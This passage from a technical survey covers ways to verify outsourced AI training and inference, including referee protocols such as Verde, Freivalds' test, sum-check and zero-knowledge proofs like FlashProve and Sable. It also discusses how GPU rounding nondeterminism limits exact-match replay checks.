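Each worker reruns 10,100 steps, or about 1 percent of the training. Because the hashes are tiny, sending 100 at once is more efficient than halving, which would take 20 rounds. Storage is a larger burden, since 100 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion parameters take up a few terabytes. Using 20 checkpoints per round reduces this to a few hundred gigabytes, but each worker then has to rerun a little over 5 percent of the training, and the search takes five rounds.

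Even a single training step may be too much for a referee to recompute on an ordinary computer, so Verde divides it further. A step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a fixed order. The workers record each operation along with the hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first record on which they differ. If the workers name different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the client's description of the model. If their inputs differ, it checks which input matches the checkpoint or the earlier operation that produced it. The referee has to compute something only if the outputs differ, and then it recomputes just that operation, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

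All of this assumes that honest workers get exactly the same numbers. If their GPUs round differently, two honest workers will dispute each other's results, and the referee will rule against the one whose rounding differs from its own. Verde therefore comes with RepOps, a software library that makes different machines add numbers in the same order. In tests on one type of data-center GPU, training a model with about a billion parameters took 67 percent longer with RepOps. On an older GPU with less memory, training took almost five times as long. TAO, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), instead lets GPUs run normally and allows small numerical differences, within a tolerance, when it settles disputes.

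The original RepOps worked only on single GPUs. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended it to a cluster of 48 GPUs and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of the roughly 85,000 steps on a PC or a Mac and check that the result matches the published hash exactly. Training took about five times as long as with ordinary optimized software, and hashing added 6 seconds to each step.

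Many auditors can each check a few steps, so none of them has to repeat the whole run. To rule out a backdoor, they must together check every step, which amounts to a second full run. If each auditor picked steps at random, covering all of them would take about a million checks, so someone would need to assign the steps.

If a model is split among strangers, a referee replaying one stage's part of a training step also needs the activations and gradients that the stage received from its neighbors. By Snewin's figures for a 7.5-billion-parameter model, a step that processes 1,000 texts would produce 67 gigabytes of activations at each boundary between stages. The workers would have to store this data or recreate it by rerunning the other stages.

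### The need for an honest challenger

A dispute begins only if someone reports a different result, so two dishonest workers who return the same wrong result never trigger one. Arun and colleagues' protocol guarantees that the referee will accept the correct result if at least one worker is honest. If both are dishonest and return different results, the referee can expose one but will still accept the other's wrong result.

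Suppose a fifth of all workers belong to one attacker. If the client picks two at random, the attacker controls both 4 percent of the time. With three workers, the chance that the attacker controls all of them falls to 0.8 percent, but the client pays for three full runs. Adding workers can also prolong a dispute. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version for many parties in which each search eliminates at least one of them, so 100 parties may need up to 100 searches. An honest worker has to take part in every search, so an attacker with many accounts could exhaust that worker's resources.

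*Game of Coding* (2026) describes optimistic verification, which blockchain systems often use to avoid the second run. One worker does the job, and its result stands unless someone challenges it. This saves computation only if challengers do not repeat every job, and challengers face the same verifier's dilemma as paid checkers.

*Verde Verification System In Production*, from Verde's developer Gensyn, proposes a compromise in which one worker does all the training and a second replays a single randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. If there are 100 intervals and the worker falsifies one, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee check random intervals. It also relies on workers wanting to maximize their earnings, but it needs most of the committee to be honest, whereas Verde needs only one honest worker.

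## Proofs of exact computation

To check a computation by replay, a verifier has to repeat it. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and a verifier can check its result with far less work than it takes to compute.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose a worker multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns the result C. Each of the n² entries in C takes n multiplications, so the worker does n³ in total. To check C, the verifier picks a list r of n random numbers and compares A(Br) with Cr. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and finally C by r. Each of these three steps takes n² multiplications, so the test takes 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

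For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the worker returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 2), the verifier gets:

Br = (17, 23)
A(Br) = (63, 143)
Cr = (63, 145)

The second numbers differ, so the verifier rejects C. The verifier would have missed the error only if the second number in r had been 0.

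Suppose the verifier picks each number in r at random from k possible values. Whatever the other numbers are, the number that multiplies a wrong entry has at most one value that makes the errors in that row cancel out. A wrong result therefore passes with probability at most 1/k. If r contains only zeros and ones, the limit is one-half, and ten tests with fresh numbers reduce it to about one in a thousand. With two billion possible values, a single test is enough. The limit is the same whether one entry is wrong or all of them, so the test works equally well against sabotage and skipped work.

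The worker must not know r before it returns C. If it knew that r was (1, 2), it could add 2 to one entry and subtract 1 from the entry to its right, and the two errors would cancel out.

### Slalom and the move to integers

Between matrix products, a network applies other functions, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and Freivalds' test does not cover these. Slalom, a system from 2019, computed them in trusted hardware, a secure area inside the processor that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with. Because secure areas are slow, an untrusted GPU multiplied the matrices, and the secure area checked each product with Freivalds' test. *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) reports that a GPU did the linear operations of an image classifier about 127 times as fast as a secure area.

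An honest GPU rounds its results, so A(Br) and Cr would rarely match exactly. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems of this kind therefore convert weights and activations to integers. With a scale of 100, for instance, a weight of 0.731 becomes 73 and an activation of 1.26 becomes 126. Their product is 9,198, which stands for 0.9198, while the exact product is 0.92106. The conversion loses some accuracy, but the loss is the same on every machine, and integer sums are the same in any order.

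Slalom also prepared part of each test in advance. Because the weights stay the same between requests, the secure area could multiply them by a secret r once and reuse the result. Hashemi and colleagues note that Slalom was not designed for training, where the weights change at every step and the preparation would have to start over.

### Checking one token at a time

During decoding, B is a single column of activations, so Freivalds' test saves no time. To check that a weight matrix M times a list x gives y, the verifier would have to multiply r by M, which takes as long as computing y. Slalom's secret preparation avoids this, but *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the secret leaks as the number of requests grows, and proposes a preparation with no secrets.

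The client could simply recompute a few random entries of y, but this would probably miss a single wrong entry. Maverick therefore encodes y first, in a way that spreads each error over many entries. A very small code of this kind turns the numbers a and b into four numbers:

a, b, a + b, a + 2b

Any change to a or b alters at least three of the four entries, so checking one at random finds it at least 75 percent of the time. If a longer code spreads every error over at least 20 percent of its entries, 100 random checks miss an error with probability at most 0.8¹⁰⁰, about two in ten billion.

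The client needs the matching combination of rows of M to check an encoded entry. These combinations depend only on the code and the weights, which are public, so anyone can compute them in advance and anyone else can check them.

In Maverick, the server runs the whole model and sends the client the results of the matrix multiplications. The client checks them and computes everything else itself. A laptop without a separate graphics card produced 7 to 15 verified tokens per second this way with Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that it could not run alone. Converting to integers changed the model's perplexity by only 0.2 percent. The method needs public weights and a fast connection (one gigabit per second in these tests).

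### Sum-check and SafetyNets

SafetyNets (2017) checks a network's computation from output back to input without sending the intermediate activations. It uses sum-check, a way to verify a long sum without adding it up.

Take the four numbers 2, 5, 3 and 7, whose sum is 17. The formula

g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy

gives these numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. It also has values everywhere else, and the verifier uses those to catch false claims. To prove that the sum is 17, the worker and the verifier do the following:

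1. The worker adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 7x.
2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 5 and 12, and checks that they add up to 17. It then picks a random x, say 10, for which the worker's formula gives 75.
3. The worker now has to prove that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 75. It sends the formula for g(10, y), which is 32 + 11y.
4. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 32 and 43, and checks that they add up to 75. It picks a random y, say 4, for which the formula gives 76.
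5. The verifier computes g(10, 4) itself. It gets 76 and accepts.

A worker that claims a sum of 18 has to send a false formula in step 1, such as 5 + 8x. For x = 10 this gives 85 instead of 75, so the worker has to send another false formula in step 3, and the verifier finds the mismatch in step 5. The worker avoids detection only if the verifier picks a number for which the true and false formulas agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so with two billion numbers to choose from, the chance of this is at most one in two billion in each round. A table with a million numbers takes 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms.

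Sum-check applies to neural networks because every entry in a matrix product is a sum. The verifier starts from the network's output. A sum-check on the last layer replaces the claim about the output with a claim about the previous layer's activations, namely the value of their formula at one random point. Each further sum-check moves the claim back one layer, until it concerns only the input, which the verifier has.

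The formulas may contain only additions and multiplications. SafetyNets therefore used networks that square their activations instead of replacing negative numbers with zero. Newer systems add lookup arguments, which let them handle ordinary networks. For a function such as the exponential, the system lists the correct output for every possible input, and the worker proves that all its input-output pairs are on the list.

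### What zero-knowledge proofs add

Sum-check requires the worker and the verifier to exchange messages, and its last step requires the weights. A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) removes both requirements. It is non-interactive because the worker sends a single proof, which anyone can check later. To produce the proof, the worker replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes of its own earlier messages. As in a non-interactive audit, the worker can then make repeated attempts to cheat, so each attempt must have almost no chance of success. Solberg (2026) calculates in *Sable* that this chance is 1 in 2¹⁰³ for a recent system.

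A succinct proof is short and takes much less work to check than the original computation. The verifier therefore has to avoid step 5 of the sum-check, because the formula for a large model depends on billions of weights. Instead, the worker makes a polynomial commitment to the weights before the first request and later proves the formula's value at the random point, much as a worker proves an opened value in TensorCommitments. The commitment also prevents the provider from switching to a smaller model, because every proof has to use the same weights.

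Some polynomial commitments, including those in TensorCommitments, need a trusted setup. Others avoid it by using error-correcting codes and Merkle trees, but this usually makes proofs larger.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one discloses some numbers calculated from the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

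### What proofs cost

The first systems were slow. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that ZKML needed about an hour to prove one run of a GPT-2 model with 81 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers rather than single tokens. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and the client can check a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

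These speeds depend heavily on the setup. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve's software on a 32-thread CPU with texts of 16 tokens. Proving took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2, or about nine tokens per minute. Making the text eight times as long increased the proving time by about 80 percent, so short texts take much more time per token.

Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from StarkWare and several universities, and introduced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The table compares the two systems, using figures from Solberg and from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

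| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens per second on one GPU | 110 | 44 |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

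Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so FlashProve has to prove only that part of the computation. FlashProve compares its proving time with a fast commercial-style setup, while Sable uses its own integer version of the model as the baseline.

FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens per second also counts all the text that the model reads. Solberg notes that, by default, each proof confirms only the single token that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but less strictly. Sable's proof covers the whole answer, including the random choice of tokens and the point where the answer ends.

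FlashProve's speed depends on handling many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for 24 requests at once, which take almost four minutes, and 17 tokens per second for a single request, which takes about a minute. At these speeds, a provider is more likely to prove a sample of its answers, or produce proofs on request, than to prove everything it sends.

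A programming error in a proof system could make it accept false proofs. FlashProve's developers therefore used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that their protocol is sound. They also wrote a second verifier in Lean, which agreed with the faster one on every test. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic still does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

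When a network is split among untrusted workers, each could prove its own stage. If each proof starts from the committed output of the previous stage, a missing or invalid proof identifies the worker responsible. *NanoZK* (2026) proves parts of layers separately, with proofs of about 3.6 kilobytes each, but so far it has measured proofs of complete layers only for networks much narrower than GPT-2.

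Training is harder to prove because it has millions of steps and each one changes the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, which covers fine-tuning with LoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 29 days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for 512 tokens in a model of the same size. Committing to the weights, which is also required, takes more than two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the whole model.

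### Hidden traps in private requests

A client that already hides its prompts from the provider can check the answers with much less computation. In secure multi-party computation, the client splits its prompt into pieces that look random, and several servers compute the answer together without any of them seeing the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to put known-answer traps inside real requests.

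The client inserts three extra tokens at random positions and has the model process them separately from the prompt, so they do not affect the answer. The servers return the model's scores for all possible next tokens at every position, and the client compares the scores for the three extra tokens with stored correct values. The servers cannot tell which positions the client will check, and with a prompt of 100 tokens, they have about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all three.

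Pal and colleagues added up the differences between the scores and the stored values. Rounding on honest GPUs produced a total of at most 10.9, while a single step of fine-tuning produced at least 471 and compression to 8 bits at least 3,499. They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20.

A variant of the method was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof in the comparison for one pass through Llama-2-7B. Most of its running time goes to hiding the prompt, so the check adds little time only for clients who want that privacy anyway.

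The trap check is also weaker than a proof. A provider that processes only half of the tokens correctly has about a one in eight chance of getting all three traps right. If it alters one of the 103 tokens, the change goes undetected 97 percent of the time. The provider cannot see what it is altering, however, so targeted sabotage is difficult.

### The proved model and the served model

A typical proof of inference shows that a particular integer version of the model with the committed weights produces a given output from a given input. The client still has to know whose weights they are. If the weights are public, anyone can compute their commitment and compare it with the one used in the proof. If they are secret, the client learns only that all the answers came from the same model.

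The integer version differs somewhat from the model that most providers serve. When Solberg compared the integer and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely token differed at 13.7 percent of positions, and the integer version's perplexity was 8.3 percent higher. For FlashProve, the most likely token differed at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. The effect on usefulness can be small. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of school math problems.

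Small differences matter for the proof because each token affects all the later ones. If the floating-point and integer versions of a model agree on 86.3 percent of tokens, and disagreements are independent, they will produce the same 20-token sequence only about 5 percent of the time. A provider therefore can't answer with its usual floating-point model and prove the answer with the integer version afterward. It has to serve the integer version, or the client has to accept a looser test.

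The integers also need an upper limit. Proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. 100 and 3 are the same number modulo 97, so a worker could substitute one for the other. Sable's prime is about two billion, and a single sum in a large model can reach a quarter of that. Solberg therefore had to prove that no step exceeds the limit.

### Proving floating-point arithmetic

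*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the floating-point computation that a provider actually runs. The provider commits to the weights and to the largest rounding error allowed for each type of operation. After answering a request, it also commits to the intermediate values. A hash then selects random blocks of the computation, and the provider proves that each is within the allowed error. Each block starts from the committed inputs, so rounding errors do not build up across blocks. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed matrix-multiplication blocks exceeded the limit.

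By default, the system's guarantee covers only providers that get at least half of the computation wrong, measured by the work it requires. Such a provider passes 105 random checks with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of passing once is less than one in a trillion. Checking three aspects of the computation this way takes 315 samples. Catching a provider that falsifies only a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples, and the proof requires 6.6 times as much work.

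A provider could also save work without exceeding the rounding limits. Song found that with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider could in theory skip 34 to 55 percent of the computation by ignoring earlier tokens that have almost no influence on the next one, and this would change the output no more than ordinary rounding does. Parts of the system are unfinished, including the full proof that it keeps the weights secret.

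In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to prove the exact floating-point arithmetic used in training. The developer publishes hashes of selected activations during training, and network taps, as in Cankaya's proposal, record the data that passes between machines. When an auditor selects a step, the developer repeats it on a GPU and proves randomly chosen parts of the result, using the same rounding rules as the GPU. The GPUs must give identical results every time, and enforcing this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. The system does not exist yet, but the researchers estimate that its total overhead for the developer would be 2 to 10 percent, not counting the proofs. They list 13 unsolved problems and think a first version would take about three years.

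### An algebraic test with a tolerance

Chen and colleagues avoid both integers and long proofs by adding a tolerance to Freivalds' test. Their system, VeriAttn, checks attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, each of the model's many attention units produces a table of up to 36 million numbers. A system like Slalom would have to send these tables back and forth between the GPU and the secure area. VeriAttn runs the whole computation on the GPU and uses the secure area only to check the results.

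For matrix products, the secure area draws the random numbers in r from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It accepts the result if no entry of A(Br) differs from Cr by more than a tolerance ε, which the researchers set by measuring honest GPUs. A wrong result passes with probability at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where σ is the size of the error in the worst row, and Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the bell curve is below z. In the earlier example with 51 instead of 50, σ is 1. If the tolerance is 0.1, the wrong result passes only if the second number in r happens to be between −0.1 and 0.1, which has a probability of 8 percent. With three independent tests, this falls to 0.05 percent. But if the tolerance is 1, as large as the error, the result passes three tests about a third of the time.

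Attention also takes the exponential of many scores, and Freivalds' test does not work for exponentials. VeriAttn uses the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Suppose the scores are 1 and 2, so the GPU should return e¹ and e². The secure area raises the returned values to secret powers, say 3 and 1, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm. The answer should be 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. This replaces thousands of exponentials with one logarithm. Without the secret powers, the GPU could double one value and halve the other, and the product would stay the same.

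With prompts of 6,000 tokens, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as a system that kept the exponentials in the secure area. Zero-knowledge proofs took about a hundred times as long as VeriAttn. But VeriAttn requires the client to trust the secure area, and the random numbers inside it must stay secret.

Chen and colleagues argue that errors within the tolerance are acceptable because language models usually cope well with small losses of precision. Their evidence comes from compressed models, whose errors are not designed to change a particular answer. A saboteur can choose errors for that purpose, and the test will almost always accept them if they are much smaller than the tolerance.

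## What exact-match tests miss

ReplayAudit and Verde accept a result only if it matches the reference in every bit. Ordinary GPUs often produce different bits for the same computation, so two honest machines can fail the test.

### Why the order of addition matters

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of leading digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, while BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two or three. Near 100 million, the 32-bit format has room for only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

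(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first and the 1 survives.

Each activation is typically a sum of thousands of products. To save time, a GPU splits the sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and combines the subtotals. Because of rounding, the result can depend on how the sum is split. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 + 1 should equal 2, but adding from left to right gives 1. Splitting the sum in the middle gives subtotals of 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, so the total is 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect on real hardware. When two lists of four numbers were multiplied on two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 returned the correct result of 0.002, but the L40S returned 0.

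The type of GPU matters because different generations of chips can add small groups of products in a different order and round them differently. For larger sums, the order depends on the kernel, the program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Software libraries contain many kernels for matrix multiplication and try to pick a fast one. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a tuning program to search for the fastest settings on three types of GPU. It chose the same settings for all three GPU types in only three of nine cases. When they repeated the search on one GPU, one of the nine choices changed.

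The choice of kernel also depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests that the GPU processes together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, so a prompt may share a batch with three others today and 20 tomorrow. The prompt's activations then change slightly, even though the model and the prompt are the same.

### How much honest machines differ

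These differences are repeatable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran the same prompt ten times on each of seven Nvidia GPU products. All ten runs on each product matched to the last bit. Results from the H100 and the H200, which share a chip design, also matched each other exactly, but results from different designs did not. Activations also differed by 1 to 5 percent between two versions of Nvidia's software.

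In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), changing the batch size changed the outputs of models that turn text into a list of numbers by at most about 0.0000001 with 32-bit numbers, 0.0001 with 16-bit numbers and 0.03 with one 8-bit format. Even the smallest difference changes the hash. When Kuehne-Schlinkert hashed whole gradients without rounding them first, the hashes differed between every pair of machines with different processors or operating systems. With another version of the software library, two of these machines produced matching hashes, so a routine upgrade could make an honest machine start or stop failing an exact test.

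Rounding can change the text when two tokens have almost the same score. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, traced one such case. At the 280th step of an answer, a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, so another token ranked first and the rest of the answer changed. With ordinary batching, the answer stayed the same only 53 percent of the time when the other requests in the batch changed.

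Cooper and colleagues tested three language models on four sets of problems, always picking the most likely token. Depending on the model and the problems, 31 to 100 percent of answers differed between at least two of three GPU types. On a single GPU, changing the batches changed up to 25 percent of answers. Such differences can affect the quality of the answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a reasoning model under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, the standard deviation was 9 percentage points for accuracy on a set of competition math problems and about 9,000 tokens for the length of a typical answer.

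### How small mismatches add up

If each token has a probability p of changing, and the changes are independent, an answer of L tokens differs somewhere with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If the chance p of a mismatch at each token is 0.1 percent, 39 percent of honest 500-token answers will fail an exact-match test, and so will 86 percent of honest 2,000-token answers. For the verifier to reject at most 1 percent of honest 500-token answers, p would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

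The real probability can be higher than 0.1 percent. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, roughly one position in 100 had a top token at most about 10 percent more likely than the runner-up. Changing the GPU typically shifted the ratio of the two probabilities by about 6 percent. At those rates, about 0.3 percent of tokens would change, which would alter 78 percent of 500-token answers. Greater precision reduces the number of changes but never eliminates them. Rounding errors a tenth as large cause about a tenth as many changes.

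A verifier can replay the worker's finished text as one prefill and check each next token, so that one changed token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. But requiring every token to match would still reject honest answers. If honest machines agree on 99 percent of tokens, fewer than 1 percent of 500-token answers will match completely.

### What matching text hides

Even if most of an answer's tokens match, the verifier has only weak evidence that the activations were right. Suppose the correct scores for the two best tokens are 8 and 6, and a worker's altered activations change them to 7.1 and 6.9. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.2, but the model still picks the same token. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, the top token was typically at least 50 times as likely as the runner-up, so the activations could usually change considerably without changing the text.

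In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped one bit in a model's key-value cache for instructions that many requests shared, then compared the answers before and after. On a trivia test, only about 0.5 percent of the previously correct answers changed. A verifier comparing the text would have accepted the other 99.5 percent, even though the model had read the damaged value for every request. On a harder multiple-choice test with longer answers, 64 percent changed.

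Substituted models can also produce mostly matching text. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had workers and a verifier pick tokens with the same random seed. The table shows how often the tokens matched for a 30-billion-parameter model.

| What the worker ran | Honest? | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the verifier | Yes | almost 100% |
| Right model, split over four GPUs | Yes | 98% |
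| Right model, older type of GPU | Yes | 97% |
| Right model, different software | Yes | 95% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | No | 97% |
| Key-value cache compressed to 8 bits | No | 96% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | No | 93% |

The honest worker with different software matched less often than both workers that used 8-bit compression, so a threshold loose enough to accept the honest worker would also accept the other two. The difference was clearer with two smaller models, where honest workers matched on about 99 percent of tokens, compared with 97 percent for 8-bit compression and 92 percent for 4-bit. A verifier can detect such differences by counting matches over thousands of tokens, but this is a statistical test rather than an exact one.

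Comparing activations exposes hidden changes. If all of a stage's activations match the replay bit for bit, the worker returned the right result for that input, though it may still cheat on inputs that nobody tests. The replay is needed even when the commitment is valid.

### What a mismatch leaves out

In the earlier example, worker B should return 20. If an honest machine returns 20.001 and a saboteur returns 10, a verifier that compares hashes finds two mismatches and cannot tell which result was almost right.

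Comparing the text of the answers helps little more, because an answer can change without a fault and can change without becoming wrong. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's programming test, the flipped bit changed 13 percent of the answers, while a harmless change in the batches changed 11 percent. About one in 43 of the answers changed by the flipped bit became wrong, and none of those changed by the batches did. On the trivia test, the flipped bit changed far fewer answers, but 59 percent of the changed ones became wrong.

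In a third test, the model had instructions not to give medical advice. At 11 of 30 randomly chosen places, flipping a bit led the model to refuse at least one request properly and then make a medical claim anyway. Here too, the flipped bit and the change in batches each altered about 17 percent of the answers.

Cankaya warns that the operator of a data center covered by an international agreement could blame rounding for differences it caused on purpose. It could, for example, send secret messages through its choices between nearly tied tokens, or run unreported work alongside the declared requests.

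### Making machines agree

Defenders of exact tests reply that the machines should produce identical results, for example by using kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. This can be slow, because the GPU can no longer use the fastest kernel for each batch. *IsoMoE* (2026) reports that such a mode in SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the throughput of Llama-3 models on H100 GPUs by up to 52 percent. *CoRun* (2026) found that three common operations took 2.1 to 5.6 times as long.

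Qi and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels but pad each prompt to a set width and always process the same number of requests together, so the GPU adds numbers in the same order each time. The answers were identical to the last bit, and the faster of their two methods took less than 1 percent longer than ordinary batching. However, the replay has to use the same GPU type, software and batch size.

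To get the same results from different GPUs, Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in every layer that multiplies activations by weights. They also avoided the GPUs' fast matrix circuits, whose rounding varies between generations. The outputs of these layers were then identical on all three GPU types. Every answer matched in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. In the other, one answer differed because the researchers had not fixed the order of addition in the attention step.

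All of these methods were built for language models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no tested equivalent for models that generate images.

### Replaying the rounding

Cankaya's approach lets workers compute as they normally do and reproduces their rounding afterward. Because the differences between honest machines are repeatable, a verifier that knows what determined the order of addition can get exactly the same numbers. The worker has to record five things:

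1. the type of GPU
2. the exact weights, in the number format it used
3. how it divided the work among GPUs, for both prefill and decoding
4. the versions of all its software, and any custom kernels
5. the batch size at every step

The first four rarely change, and the fifth is one whole number per step. If a server mixes prefill and decoding in the same batch, it also has to record each request's stage and length. The content of the other requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests, so the verifier does not need to see other clients' prompts.

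Cankaya tested this with unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models, without turning on any special settings. The tests covered A100, A40, H100, H200 and L40S GPUs and models from several developers, using 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results, except for some of the models with compressed weights. Results also stayed the same when a model's layers were divided among one, two or four A100s, because passing activations between GPUs only copies numbers and so adds no rounding differences.

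The verifier does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. This requires knowing the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which Nvidia does not fully document. Badash and colleagues worked out the order with sums like the ones above. They gave the GPU large numbers that cancel each other, mixed with tiny ones. If the tiny numbers affected the total, the GPU had added the large ones together first. By repeating this with different groups of numbers, they reconstructed the whole order and exactly reproduced products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

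Cankaya's program extends this to the other operations in a language model. For one layer's attention step on a 4,000-token text, it computed 71 million numbers, all identical to an A100's. It also reproduced a complete run of a 4-billion-parameter model for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

Imitating a GPU this way is slow, so the verifier would check only a sample. If 0.1 percent of a data center's records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one. Judging from Cankaya's figures, checking this many per day would take 30 or more server processors for a large model and requests of 6,000 tokens. The worker could save only a hash of its last activations, since the verifier can reproduce those activations exactly.

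### Where exact replay stops working

Some kernels use atomic additions, in which parts of the GPU add subtotals to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The order changes from run to run, and no record of the setup can reproduce it. Cankaya traced this problem to atomic additions in certain kernels for models with compressed weights. Switching one of the affected models to a different kernel solved it.

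Cankaya's tests found no other source of true randomness, but Qi and colleagues found one. On an H100, one model gave up to three different answers to the same prompt, even with no other requests in the batch. The cause was Nvidia's default software for the attention step, and turning it off made the answers identical. A worker may therefore have to avoid certain software as well as record what it uses.

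With texts of 100 tokens, the program that imitates GPUs got 38 percent of the numbers wrong in one operation on an H100, because Nvidia's library had selected a kernel whose workings are secret. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models. Cankaya tested only Nvidia GPUs and did not test training, where atomic additions are more common. Xia and colleagues replayed fine-tuning exactly, but had to make the GPU add in a fixed order.

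Prefill and decoding also round differently. A verifier that requires an exact match for a decoded answer therefore cannot run the whole text as one prefill, and loses much of the efficiency that makes replay practical for language models.

### Which objections remain

Where these conditions hold, honest workers pass an exact replay, which answers the main objection to exact-match tests. The verifier can compare activations as well as text, and a dishonest worker can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. Exact replay can also detect changes that a looser comparison would miss. When Cankaya replayed work from an A100 on an H100 without imitating the A100's rounding, a different batch size had no more effect than the change of GPU. Exact replay can expose the different batch size, which matters if the worker is hiding extra requests in the batch. The verifier also does not have to trust the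 worker's records, since false records will usually cause a mismatch.

A mismatch can result from sabotage, a hardware fault or a mistake in the records, and an exact-match test does not distinguish between them. In a data center with uniform equipment and careful records, accidental mismatches may be rare enough to investigate one by one. A network of volunteers would have more accidental mismatches, and its verifier would need to know the exact rounding behavior of every GPU and software version in use. Cankaya's tests used only data-center GPUs, whereas many volunteers have consumer models.

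Karvonen and colleagues therefore expect that verifiers will still need statistical tests wherever workers use different hardware and software. *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and argues that a result should count as correct if it lies within a tolerance suited to the model and the operation, since users rarely care about the last bit. Volunteers could then keep their own hardware and software, but a saboteur could hide small changes within the tolerance, as with VeriAttn.

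## Measuring activation drift against a recomputed reference

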